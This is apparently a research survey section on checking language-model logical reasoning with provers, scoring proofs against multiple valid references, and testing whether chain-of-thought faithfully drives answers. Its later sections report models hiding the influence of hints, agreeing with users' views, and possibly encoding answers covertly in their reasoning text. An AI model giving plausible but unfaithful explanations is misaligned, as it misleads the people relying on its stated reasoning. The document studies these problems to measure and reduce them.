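Contradictory formulas caused most of the mistakes in Hybrid Reasoning's repair stage, accounting for 41 of the 52 changed answers that were wrong. Of these 41, 39 were on ProverQA, which has many "either ... or" statements. All 41 answers became "true" because the system tries the goal before its negation. Another 28 answers also came from contradictory formulas but happened to be right.

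Canoğlu and Qara calculated what would happen if the system refused to change an answer when the formulas contradict each other. On ProverQA, the share of changes that were right would rise from 78.4% to 96.4%, but accuracy would fall by 1.5 points because the system would lose correct answers it had reached by luck. Without those answers, its accuracy on ProverQA is closer to 77.3% than 78.8%, which is still above Logic-LM's 73.9%. A simple safeguard is to try to prove both the goal and its negation. Their whole-problem method does this and answers "uncertain" if it can prove both.

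### LogicGuide: writing only steps that a prover allows

A prover can also stop a model from writing invalid steps. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LogicGuide, which connects a language model to a prover called Peano. The model first translates the facts, rules and goal into logic. Each time the model starts an inference, Peano lists every conclusion that follows in a single step, and LogicGuide blocks any text that does not match one of them.

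For the theory about Anne and Bob, the first list would contain "Anne is nice" and "Bob is big". The model could not write "Anne is quiet" as an inference yet. If it chose "Anne is nice", the next list would include "Anne is quiet". The model still has to choose, as the selector does in Selection-Inference, but the prover draws the conclusions.

With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost perfect on PrOntoQA, and their accuracy on ProofWriter rose from about chance to 80%. These tests left out problems with the answer "unknown". LLaMA 13B, a smaller model, did worse on ProofWriter with LogicGuide than without it because its translations were inconsistent, such as using `sees` in one formula and `see` in another.

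Such errors usually left the model with no proof rather than a false one. Models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly after leaving out a "not". When no further inference was possible, they declined to answer 78% of the time, although no example in their prompts showed this. They could also fail by making valid inferences that did not lead to the goal.

LogicGuide controls only the formal steps. The model writes the English between them freely and can ignore what it has just proved. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam is a sheep, then objected that Sam was a snake and gave up, although the problem included no premise that a snake cannot be a sheep.

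Certified proofs also make better training data. A model can train on its own solutions that reached the right answer, but on a true-or-false test many of those solutions contain bad reasoning. Poesia and colleagues found that this kind of training did not meaningfully improve LLaMA 13B on PrOntoQA without LogicGuide. With LogicGuide, accuracy rose from 72% to 80% when the model trained on all its correct answers, and to as much as 86% when it trained only on correct answers with a certified proof.

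### SymStep: checking for contradictions only

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker check. Its system solves logic puzzles in which, for example, each person has a different pet and a different house. The language model makes one claim at a time, such as "Alice has the cat". A program keeps a table of the remaining options, removes the cat from everyone else's options, and fills in any entry that has only one left. If a claim leaves someone with no option, the program rejects it and gives the reason.

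This check ensures that a claim is consistent with the earlier ones, not that it follows from the clues. In the theory about Anne and Bob, "Bob is quiet" would pass because nothing contradicts it. In a puzzle with a single solution, a wrong guess will often lead to a contradiction later. But the theories in this report usually leave many things open, so a consistency check would not be enough for them.

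A second version of SymStep also gives the model a hint after each step, identifying the open entry with the fewest remaining options. On 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench, Claude Haiku solved 80% with the check alone and 97% with hints added. Chain of thought scored 0%, which is surprisingly low for puzzles with as few as two houses. A fault in reading the output had produced false zeros for another model in the same study, so the size of the improvement over chain of thought is uncertain.

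Usmanova and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on six puzzles, with three runs of each. The model solved every puzzle with only the hints and 72% with only the check. When it failed with only the check, it went in circles rather than making false claims. This agrees with Hybrid Reasoning, where the steps were mostly valid and the models stopped too soon. In both systems, helping the model find the next step improved accuracy more than checking its steps did.

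### CPUNeSy: controlling which premises enter the solver

A prover cannot detect an invented premise if the translator includes it among the formulas. CPUNeSy, by Li and colleagues, therefore does not allow the language model to state as a fact anything that a rule is supposed to derive. In the theory about Anne and Bob, "nice", "quiet" and "big" appear in the conclusions of rules, so the model could write facts only about who is kind, young or rough, and could not add "Anne is quiet". This restriction suits CPUNeSy's legal tasks, but if a theory also listed "Anne is nice" as a fact, the model could not write it.

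The restriction still allows false facts of the permitted kind, such as "Bob is young", which would imply that Bob is quiet. CPUNeSy therefore translates each question twice and withholds its answer if the two results differ. In some tests, it also has a language model compare the facts with the source text.

On 240 legal questions that each needed two to four steps, a plain solver with a single translation got 237 right. CPUNeSy answered 233, all correctly, and withheld answers to the other seven. The controls slightly lowered overall accuracy but led to fewer wrong answers.

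Comparing the facts with the source had a similar effect on ContractNLI, a set of questions about contracts. With a DeepSeek model, 252 wrong answers remained after the two translations agreed. The comparison removed 63 of them, but it also removed 51 correct answers. With the Seed model, it removed 14 correct answers and only 8 of the 128 wrong ones. The language model that checks the facts can misread a sentence in the same way as the one that translated it, and the mistake then passes both the comparison and the solver.

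## Scoring a proof when several are valid

Comparing a proof with one stored reference penalizes valid alternatives. For example, if the reference proves "Anne is quiet" through R1, a valid proof through R2 scores lower. The size of the penalty depends on the measure.

### Comparing a proof with one reference

Exact match gives 1 if the two trees are the same, ignoring the order of the premises, and 0 otherwise, so the proof through R2 scores 0.

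Jaccard overlap gives partial credit. It is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of items in either set. Creswell and Shanahan used it on ProofWriter to compare leaves, intermediate conclusions and whole steps. For Anne it works out like this:

```
Leaves
  reference:   F1, R1, F2, R3
  system:      F2, R2, R3
  shared:      F2, R3                    (2)
  in either:   F1, F2, R1, R2, R3        (5)
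  overlap:     2/5 = 0.40

Steps
  reference:   {F1, R1} → nice    {nice, F2, R3} → quiet
  system:      {F2, R2} → nice    {nice, F2, R3} → quiet
  shared:      the second step           (1)
  in either:   three different steps     (3)
  overlap:     1/3 = 0.33
```

The F1 score (unrelated to fact F1) is a similar measure. It is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. For the leaves, it is 4/7, or 0.57.

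Dalvi and colleagues' official measures for EntailmentBank include F1 scores for leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions. A program first pairs each intermediate conclusion in the system's tree with the reference conclusion that rests on the most similar set of leaves. A step then counts as correct if its premises match those of the reference step. An intermediate conclusion counts as correct if BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar two sentences are, scores the pair above 0.28. On 300 pairs that Dalvi and colleagues scored by hand, BLEURT accepted 88% of the good matches and 20% of the bad ones. The overall score is 1 only if the leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions are all correct.

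The pairing rule penalizes the proof through R2. "Anne is nice" rests on F2 and R2 in the system's tree and on F1 and R1 in the reference. The two sets don't overlap, so the program pairs the system's conclusion with a blank and marks it wrong, although the reference words it identically. The last step then fails too, because one of its premises has no match in the reference.

Here are the scores of four possible proofs when the reference goes through R1:

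| Proof | Valid? | Exact match | Leaf overlap | Step overlap | Leaf F1 score | Step F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through R2 | yes | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0 |
| F1, R1, F2 and R3 in a single step | yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Through R1, but without F2 | no | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| F1 and R3 only | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

No column ranks both valid proofs above both invalid ones. The third proof applies R3 without showing that Anne is young, yet it scores at least as well as the proof through R2 on every measure.

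Dalvi and colleagues also found valid proofs in real output that scored poorly because they differed from the reference. In one kind of case, the reference tree combined three sentences in a single step, while the system reached the same goal in two steps and scored 100% for leaves but 0% for steps. Of 50 trees that the measures had marked as imperfect, about a quarter were valid. For tasks where a system searches a large collection of sentences, they removed sentences similar to the reference leaves to reduce the number of possible alternative trees.

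Jaccard overlap also ignores the order of the steps. Creswell and Shanahan warn that this may inflate the scores of systems that write a late conclusion without first deriving what it depends on. On ProofWriter, two of their baselines had the highest overlap for intermediate conclusions but a lower overlap for leaves, which suggests that these baselines reached the right conclusions from the wrong premises.

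Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the EntailmentBank measures do not account for other valid trees, and that this problem is worst for long proofs. They therefore compared proofs of different lengths using the leaves, which valid trees often share. The leaf scores still fell clearly once proofs had more than one or two steps, so long proofs are harder, but probably by less than the other measures indicate.

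### Accepting any proof on a list

The simplest remedy, which ProofWriter uses, is to store every correct proof and accept any of them. The proof through R2 would then get full marks.

Accounting for multiple valid proofs matters most when scoring deep problems. According to *multiPRover*, about 13% of the questions in RuleTaker's depth-5 set have more than one proof. Within that set, the share rises with question depth, from 7.2% at depth 0 to 23.1% at depth 5.

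A list of valid proofs needs a rule for what to leave out, since anyone can lengthen a proof with unnecessary steps. For example, a proof of "Anne is quiet" is still valid if it also derives "Bob is big", which it does not need. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists only minimal derivations, which have no unnecessary steps. Its 1,379 problems are about legal and financial rules, including rules that override or combine other rules. Each problem has 192 minimal derivations on average. Wu, Xu and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds every minimal derivation, provided that the rules are not circular and the formal version captures every permitted inference.

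Even a complete list of valid proofs does not help much if the comparison is loose. One evaluation compared models' reasoning with reference texts using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. The 16 model configurations answered between 45% and 66% of the questions correctly, but their BERTScores were all between 0.73 and 0.75.

### Generating several proofs: multiPRover

If a question has several proofs, a system can also try to produce all of them. multiPRover, a 2021 successor to PRover, generates up to three proof graphs per question. One version predicts all three at once. The other works iteratively, using each proof as input for the next and stopping when it produces an empty graph.

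Training such a system raises its own scoring problem, because a set of proofs has no natural order. Suppose the training data lists Anne's proof through R1 first, and the model generates the proof through R2 first. If training compared first with first and second with second, it would penalise two correct proofs. multiPRover therefore uses the pairing with the smallest total error:

```
loss = min over all pairings of  Σ (node error + edge error of each pair)
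```

At test time, precision is the share of the system's proofs that match a reference proof, and recall is the share of reference proofs that the system finds. Full accuracy requires the right answer and exactly the right set of proofs. A system that returned only the proof through R2 for Anne would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a full accuracy of 0. These are the results on the depth-5 set:

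| System | Right answers | Proof precision | Proof recall | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover, one proof | 99.3% | 87.1% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| PRover, always three proofs | 99.3% | 33.3% | 86.7% | 0% |
| multiPRover, all at once | 99.5% | 87.2% | 87.3% | 83.8% |
| multiPRover, iterative | 99.5% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% |

Asking PRover for three proofs mostly added wrong ones. The iterative multiPRover improved precision and recall, but a system that gave exactly one correct proof for every question would have reached 92% recall on this set. Few of the questions have several proofs, so getting the first one right still mattered more than finding the others.

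Of the iterative version's incorrect proofs, 58% had more nodes and edges than the reference. The scores still come from matching graphs against a list, so this approach needs a complete list as much as the previous one does.

### Judging each step by itself

A scorer can also check whether each step follows from what came before. Saparov and He did this for PrOntoQA in 2022. PrOntoQA's sentences come from a simple grammar, so a program can turn each sentence of a model's reasoning back into a formula and test it. Any step the program cannot read counts as wrong.

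The analysis classifies a step in three ways:

- *Validity.* A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rule that the reference proofs use, modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs another sound rule, and otherwise invalid.
- *Atomicity.* A step is atomic if it applies a rule exactly once. A step that skips an intermediate conclusion is non-atomic.
- *Utility.* A step is misleading if it leads away from the reference proof, and otherwise "correct".

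One of their examples has the goal "Fae is not herbivorous". The given statements include "Fae is a cat", "Cats are carnivores", "Carnivores are not herbivorous" and "Carnivores are mammals".

| Step | Category |
|---|---|
| Fae is a cat, and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore | strictly valid, atomic, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore, and carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal | strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
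| Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous (skipping "Fae is a carnivore") | strictly valid, non-atomic, correct |
| Cats are carnivores, and carnivores are not herbivorous, so cats are not herbivorous | broadly valid, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a cat | invalid |

A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the goal, so it can still contain invalid steps outside that path. Proof accuracy has four versions, which differ in the steps they allow on the path. The strictest allows only strictly valid, atomic, correct steps. The second also allows skipped conclusions, the third allows broadly valid steps, and the most permissive allows any valid step.

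Saparov and He compared these versions with label accuracy in 48 experiments on GPT-3 models. Label accuracy tracked the most permissive version best and the strictest version poorly. They concluded that the permissive version is the best measure of reasoning and that label accuracy is also a good one. The argument is somewhat circular, since it uses each measure to support the other. It also compares averages over whole experiments, which can agree even when individual right answers have bad proofs, as most of PaLM's right answers did on ProofWriter.

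The step categories were more informative than the totals. In five-step proofs about made-up categories, 93.2% of the largest model's steps were strictly valid. Yet its accuracy on these problems fell to about chance when the sentences came in the reverse of the proof's order. Incorrect proofs usually first departed from the reference with a misleading step, not an invalid one. The model sometimes returned to the reference proof, but this became less likely the longer it had been away from it. A model can therefore take mostly valid steps and still finish few proofs.

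Judging whether a step is useful requires a reference proof, though judging whether it is valid does not. PrOntoQA can label a step misleading because each problem has only one proof. If Fae's theory also included the rule that mammals are not herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" would be a useful step in a second proof, but a scorer that compared it only with the first proof would label it misleading.

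In *StatEval* (2025), a test of statistical reasoning, a language model first checks whether an answer follows the same strategy as the reference solution. If it does, the grader compares the two step by step; otherwise, it evaluates the answer's own assumptions and logic.

### Running a checker on the whole proof

A symbolic checker can score a proof without a reference proof, most easily when the proof is already in formal notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write, check and complete proofs in a small formal language whose description fits in a short prompt. Their checker ignores minor notation errors and reports the first real error, which separates models that planned a good proof but wrote it down badly from models that had no good plan. The strongest models were often surprisingly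 good at planning even when they got details wrong.

The scores also differ more between models than scores on answer-only tests do. On one of the basic proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems graded by final answer, the three models were within four points of each other.

Proofs in English need a translator first. LogicGraph, from February 2026, combines translation and checking with problems that have many known proofs.

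### LogicGraph: how many proofs a model can find

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, define a proof by the given statements it uses. A set of statements S is a minimal support for the goal G if S entails G and no smaller part of S does:

```
S ⊢ G,  and  S′ ⊬ G  for every proper subset S′ of S
```

"Anne is quiet" has two minimal supports, {F1, R1, F2, R3} and {F2, R2, R3}. The task is to find all of them.

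A program builds each problem backward from its goal. To make a problem like Anne's, it would start with "Anne is quiet" and choose one of seven basic argument forms, such as modus ponens. It would then create premises from which the goal follows by that form, and repeat the process on those premises until the proof was deep enough. To add a second proof, the program returns to an intermediate conclusion, such as "Anne is nice", and creates another way to reach it.

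The program gives each new premise a symbol that appears nowhere else, unless the symbol is meant to be shared. For example, the second route to "Anne is nice" could start from "Anne is generous". Otherwise, premises from different routes could combine into proofs that the program had not recorded.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, then gives the symbols meanings and writes the problem in English. Prover9 checks that every planned step is valid, that the goal follows, and that the premises do not contradict each other. These checks do not cover unplanned proofs, so the claim that the list of proofs is complete depends on the symbols being separate. If the language model gave two symbols the same meaning, the problem could have a proof that is not on the list.

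The final set has 900 problems with 2 to 19 proofs each and an average depth of about six. One third have two to four proofs, one third have five to seven, and the rest have eight or more. Proofs that share intermediate reasoning form a family. One problem has 13 proofs in five families.

To grade an answer, a language model separates its proofs, spells out references such as "from the previous step", and translates every step into formulas. Prover9 then tests whether each conclusion follows from its cited premises, and whether the goal follows from only the given statements the proof uses. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the translator, this method matched human judgments on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. The best language-model judges without a prover matched them on about 87% of steps and 84% of proofs, even when given reference proofs.

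Wu and colleagues asked 16 model configurations, all from 2025, for as many independent proofs as possible:

| Model | Found at least one valid proof | Valid share of its proofs | Share of all proofs found | Share of families found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.1% | 90.1% | 59.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 73.4% | 51.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.2% | 76.9% | 45.8% | 69.1% |
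| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.6% | 67.0% | 41.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88.0% | 77.0% | 39.8% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 72.2% | 48.2% | 29.0% | 44.9% |
| o3 | 58.3% | 50.8% | 17.9% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0% | 52.0% | 16.5% | 31.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 25.9% | 16.2% | 27.4% |
| o4-mini | 57.8% | 51.4% | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7% | 47.8% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
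| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 36.1% | 12.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% | 13.9% | 8.2% | 14.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21.1% | 8.5% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2% | 10.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% |

The best model found a valid proof for nearly every problem but missed about 40% of the proofs available. The share it found fell from 70.0% on the problems with the fewest proofs to 48.5% on those with the most, which Wu and colleagues present as a failure to explore. The number it found still rose, though not in proportion to the number available, from at most 2.8 (70.0% of four or fewer) to at least 3.9 (48.5% of eight or more).

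On one problem with four proofs in three families, o3 wrote several solutions that were all the same proof. Gemini 3 Pro found three of the four proofs, and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B found all four. All three models would have scored perfectly on a test that asked for one proof.

Most errors were in the logic, not in reading the problem. When models could not connect the premises to the goal, they tended to invent an intermediate conclusion or leave out a premise.

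### How to grade a set of proofs

A grader should check each step against only the premises that step cites, and count a proof as correct only if the whole trace is valid and ends in the goal or its negation.

An evaluation should report label accuracy, proof accuracy and the share of valid steps together, because each can be high while another is low. It should calculate the first two over all problems. When Creswell and Shanahan measured overlap, they left out the problems that a system answered with "unknown", which makes it hard to compare systems that give up at different rates. Exact match is still useful for comparison with older results, as long as the evaluation includes the number of reference proofs used. If the task is to find several proofs, the evaluation should also include precision and recall.

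A person should read a sample of the proofs whenever the sentences are freely worded or a language model translates or judges them. The sample should include both accepted and rejected proofs, since a checker can accept invalid proofs and reject valid ones. Dalvi and colleagues and Kazemi and colleagues each read 50 proofs, which is enough for only a rough estimate of the share that are valid. If 58% of the 50 are valid, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 375 proofs.

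The reader should look for these ways in which a bad or useless step can pass:

| Step | Why it can pass | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All seven statements → "Anne is quiet" | It is valid, but shows no reasoning | Allow one rule per step |
| "Anne is nice", F2 and R3 → "Anne is nice" | A copied premise always follows | Reject conclusions that are already known |
| "Anne is nice" and F2 → "Anne is quiet" | A language-model judge may supply the missing R3 | Use a prover that sees only the cited premises |
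| Contradictory formulas → anything | A contradiction implies every statement | Test whether the cited premises are consistent |

Wu and colleagues found a real case of the third kind. A model concluded that something was controlled because it was operational and had dispensers, but did not cite the rule that connects these facts. Prover9 rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. In another case, Prover9 accepted a valid step that combined several inferences, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected it.

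A translator that sees the whole problem could also add R3 to the cited premises while tidying up the proof. Prover9 would then accept a step that the model never justified.

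## Testing whether the answer depends on the proof

A model can guess that "Anne is quiet" is proved and write a valid proof afterwards. Checking the steps, even with Prover9, does not reveal the guess.

Creswell and colleagues tried to rule out such guesses through the design of Selection-Inference, by limiting what each part of the system can read:

| Method | Input for writing a conclusion | Input for giving the answer |
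|---|---|---|
| One-pass ProofWriter | theory, goal and the answer | theory and goal |
| Chain of thought | theory, goal and earlier reasoning | theory, goal and all the reasoning |
| Selection-Inference | the selected statements | the last conclusion |

One-pass ProofWriter generates the answer before the proof, so the proof cannot influence the answer. Chain of thought puts the reasoning first, but the model still has the theory and goal in its input when it answers, so the answer may not depend on the reasoning. In Selection-Inference, the answer has to depend on the proof, because the model can draw it only from the last conclusion and can draw each conclusion only from the statements selected for it.

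Creswell and Shanahan relaxed this slightly in their later version. On ProofWriter, the part that gives the answer also reads the goal, because it has to compare the goal with the last conclusion. The goal alone doesn't reveal the answer, since its negation is also in the data. On multiple-choice questions, this part reads the answer choices instead.

Researchers call this faithfulness by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to decide whether someone will reoffend.

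Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any claim that a system is interpretable by design as unproven until tests support it. The tests should not rely on people's ratings of how good an explanation looks, because those ratings measure plausibility. They should not rely on the correct answers either, because a faithful explanation can lead to a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness, since almost any method will fail on some input.

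### Changing the theory

One test is to change the theory and see whether the answer changes as it should. For the goal "Anne is quiet", these are the correct results:

| Change to the theory | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Delete F3 and R4 | proved, by the same proof |
| Delete F1 | proved, but only through R2 |
| Delete F2 | unknown |
| Delete R3 | unknown |

A system that answers "proved" whenever a rule ends in "quiet" would be right in every case except the third, so a test with too few changes could miss the shortcut.

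Creswell and Shanahan ran two tests of this kind on the version of their system without search. They compared it with two baselines that write a whole proof and then the answer. One baseline writes the premises out in words, and the other, EntailmentWriter, cites them by label.

In the first test, each EntailmentBank question came with the statements from a different question. In the second, each ProofWriter problem kept the rules that its proof needed but lost all its facts. These are the shares of right answers:

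| System | EntailmentBank, right statements | Random statements | ProofWriter, full theory | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and inference | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof and answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

Removing the facts lowered the separated system's score by 48.8 points. The proof-and-answer baseline lost only about 4.3 points, so most of its accuracy did not come from the facts. EntailmentWriter lost 0.1 points, but it scored only 53.5% with the full theory and guessing would score about 50%, so the small drop is weak evidence about whether it used the facts.

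The EntailmentBank result is weaker evidence than it looks. With four answer choices, guessing scores 25%, so both baselines scored close to chance when given random statements. The separated system scored well below chance partly because it could answer "unknown", which the baselines could not. Measuring dependence by the number of right answers has this drawback. Counting how often each system changed its answer would have distinguished guessing from declining to answer.

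The separated system's 29.5% accuracy on ProofWriter also needs an explanation, since no valid proof was possible without facts. It answered "unknown" in 69.7% of cases and gave a definite answer in the other 30.3%, and nearly all of those definite answers were right.

The model probably got these answers from the rules alone. Under one ProofWriter rule, the lion is nice if the cow visits the lion and something visits the cow. An inference module that receives only this rule can write "the lion is nice" without evidence that anything visits the cow. Since the test kept only rules from the correct proof, that conclusion would usually be true. The answer would then depend on the trace, as the design is meant to ensure, but the trace would be invalid.

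### Invented premises

An invented premise gives a model another way around the theory, because the model can base its answer on something it remembers or makes up. Creswell and Shanahan counted the EntailmentBank problems in which each system used a statement that was not in the input:

| System | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and answer | 10% | 60% |
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 3% | 0% |
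| One model, no search | 15% | 23% |
| One model, with search | 18% | 40% |
| Selection and inference, with or without search | 1% | 0% |

The two systems that cite statements by label almost never invented premises. The separated system's remaining 1% probably came from badly formatted selector output, which a program could filter out. Search made the single model invent premises more often, perhaps because an invented premise can make a step look more useful. On ProofWriter, whose sentences follow fixed templates, no system invented premises in more than 4% of problems.

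The inference module can still draw a wrong conclusion from real premises. Given a correct selection from ProofWriter, it wrote the expected conclusion at least 99.9% of the time. On EntailmentBank, only 64% of its conclusions were similar enough to the reference to count as correct. The similarity score is sometimes wrong, so the true share may differ, but inference is clearly less reliable on ordinary English.

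### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a similar restriction on general questions. Their method, factored decomposition, works as follows:

1. The model splits the question into subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. The model answers each subquestion in a new context that does not contain the original question. The answers can then fill in later subquestions, and the model repeats this until it has enough information.
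3. The model reads the original question again, together with all the subquestions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model generated sub-questions about when each band formed, got the answers 1996 and 2004, and answered yes.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. They used a model related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four test sets. Two sets contain questions that need several steps, one contains school science questions, and one contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

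Two of their tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). One cuts the reasoning off after each step and records whether the model already gives the answer it gives after the full reasoning. The other inserts a mistake into one step, has the model rewrite everything after it, and records whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not be using its reasoning.

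Two further tests use misleading prompts. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the correct answer to every worked example is choice A. The model never mentioned either influence in the reasoning the researchers read, so any loss of accuracy suggests that the answer did not depend only on the stated reasoning.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
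|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting off the reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example had answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Accuracy with separate contexts was 4.2 points lower than with chain of thought, but 2.1 points higher than when answering directly after seeing worked examples. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, separate contexts did better than chain of thought. The figures imply about 73% right answers with separate contexts and 65% with chain of thought.

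The intermediate method, which writes subquestions in one text, accounted for 19.1 of the 24 points gained on inserted mistakes, so most of the gain came from the question-and-answer format rather than from hiding information. But the same format made the model more vulnerable to a wrong suggestion, and only the separate contexts reduced that problem. Hiding the original question helped most when the question contained something misleading.

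The protection was incomplete because the model reads the original question, including the suggestion, both when it chooses the subquestions and when it gives the final answer. Selection-Inference has the same weakness in its selector but not in its inference module.

An additional experiment shows how easily such results can mislead. Users described their views before asking a question, and the researchers counted how often the model's answers disagreed with those views. A neutral model should disagree about half the time. This model disagreed 14.7% of the time when it answered subquestions in separate contexts and 4.7% of the time with chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count the difference as a gain in faithfulness. The model had openly reasoned about what the user would want, and with separate contexts it probably just left the user's views out of its subquestions.

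### When an unchanged answer is not a sign of guessing

The tests that alter reasoning give different results on different tasks. Lanham and colleagues found that chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. A model may rely more on its reasoning when it cannot solve the problem without it.

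An answer can also stay the same because the reasoning contains more than one proof. If a trace derives "Anne is nice" through both R1 and R2, deleting only one derivation should not change the answer, so a fair test would have to remove both. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) states the general limit that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them.

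Not every statistical measure is reliable either. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. A measure based on how much the answer probabilities changed without the reasoning ranked the two models in the wrong order.

### Newer tests of restricted information

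Instead of testing whether a model uses its reasoning, a developer can train it to answer from the reasoning alone. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had a model read a question and write its reasoning, then removed the question before the model answered. They compared this with similar training in which the question stayed visible:

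| Test set | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (simple maths problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question lowered scores only slightly on three of the sets but by 13.2 points on MMLU. The trained model was also more sensitive to damaged reasoning, as it should be if its answers depend on the reasoning.

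However, the model still receives the question while it writes the reasoning, so it could compute an answer early and encode it in the text, perhaps in a form people would not notice. Viteri and colleagues consider a hidden code unlikely, partly because other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could also use the reasoning. They do not claim that the text reflects everything that happens inside the model. Selection-Inference is stricter because it hides the question from the model that writes each conclusion as well as from the part that answers.

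Luo, Nahian and colleagues (September 2026) retested factored decomposition with newer models in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They used questions designed to reveal social bias, such as which of two people at a conference knew her material, when the text does not contain the answer. Their score measures how well the influence of each piece of information on the answer matches how often the explanation mentions it, with 1 being a perfect match.

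They also tested their own method, in which the model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second model then deletes everything in the question that the explanation did not mention, and the first model answers the shortened question without seeing its earlier response.

| Model | Plain answer and explanation | Separate subquestions | Deletion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
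| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

Separate subquestions raised the score with every model, but the margins of error overlap, so the gains may be due to chance. With Qwen3.5-27B, the subquestions did not reduce the number of influences missing from the explanations, while deletion cut it from 12 to 6. Luo and colleagues' explanation, which also applies to Selection-Inference, is that the model still reads the full input when it decides what to ask.

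Deletion would be easy to apply to a proof. After a system proves "Anne is quiet" through R1, a program could delete every premise except F1, F2, R1 and R3 and run the system again. If the answer changed, either something outside the proof influenced it or the system's results vary from run to run. Such variation limited the method on Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different information each time.

### Data flow and internal computation

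Faithfulness by construction concerns which text reaches which part of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition also covers what happens inside each model, since that is part of the reasoning behind a prediction. A trace can record exactly which statements the inference module received without recording how the module used them.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, found this gap in an earlier kind of modular system. Each module had a name and an intended job, but its output often didn't match that job, so the diagram of modules was not a faithful explanation. Training the modules on the correct intermediate results helped considerably, with little loss of accuracy. Creswell and Shanahan's inference module has the advantage of being trained on individual steps.

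Jia and colleagues divide faithfulness into three properties that researchers can test separately:

- *Sufficiency:* the reasoning contains enough information to determine the answer.
- *Completeness:* once the reasoning is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer.
- *Necessity:* changing the reasoning changes the answer.

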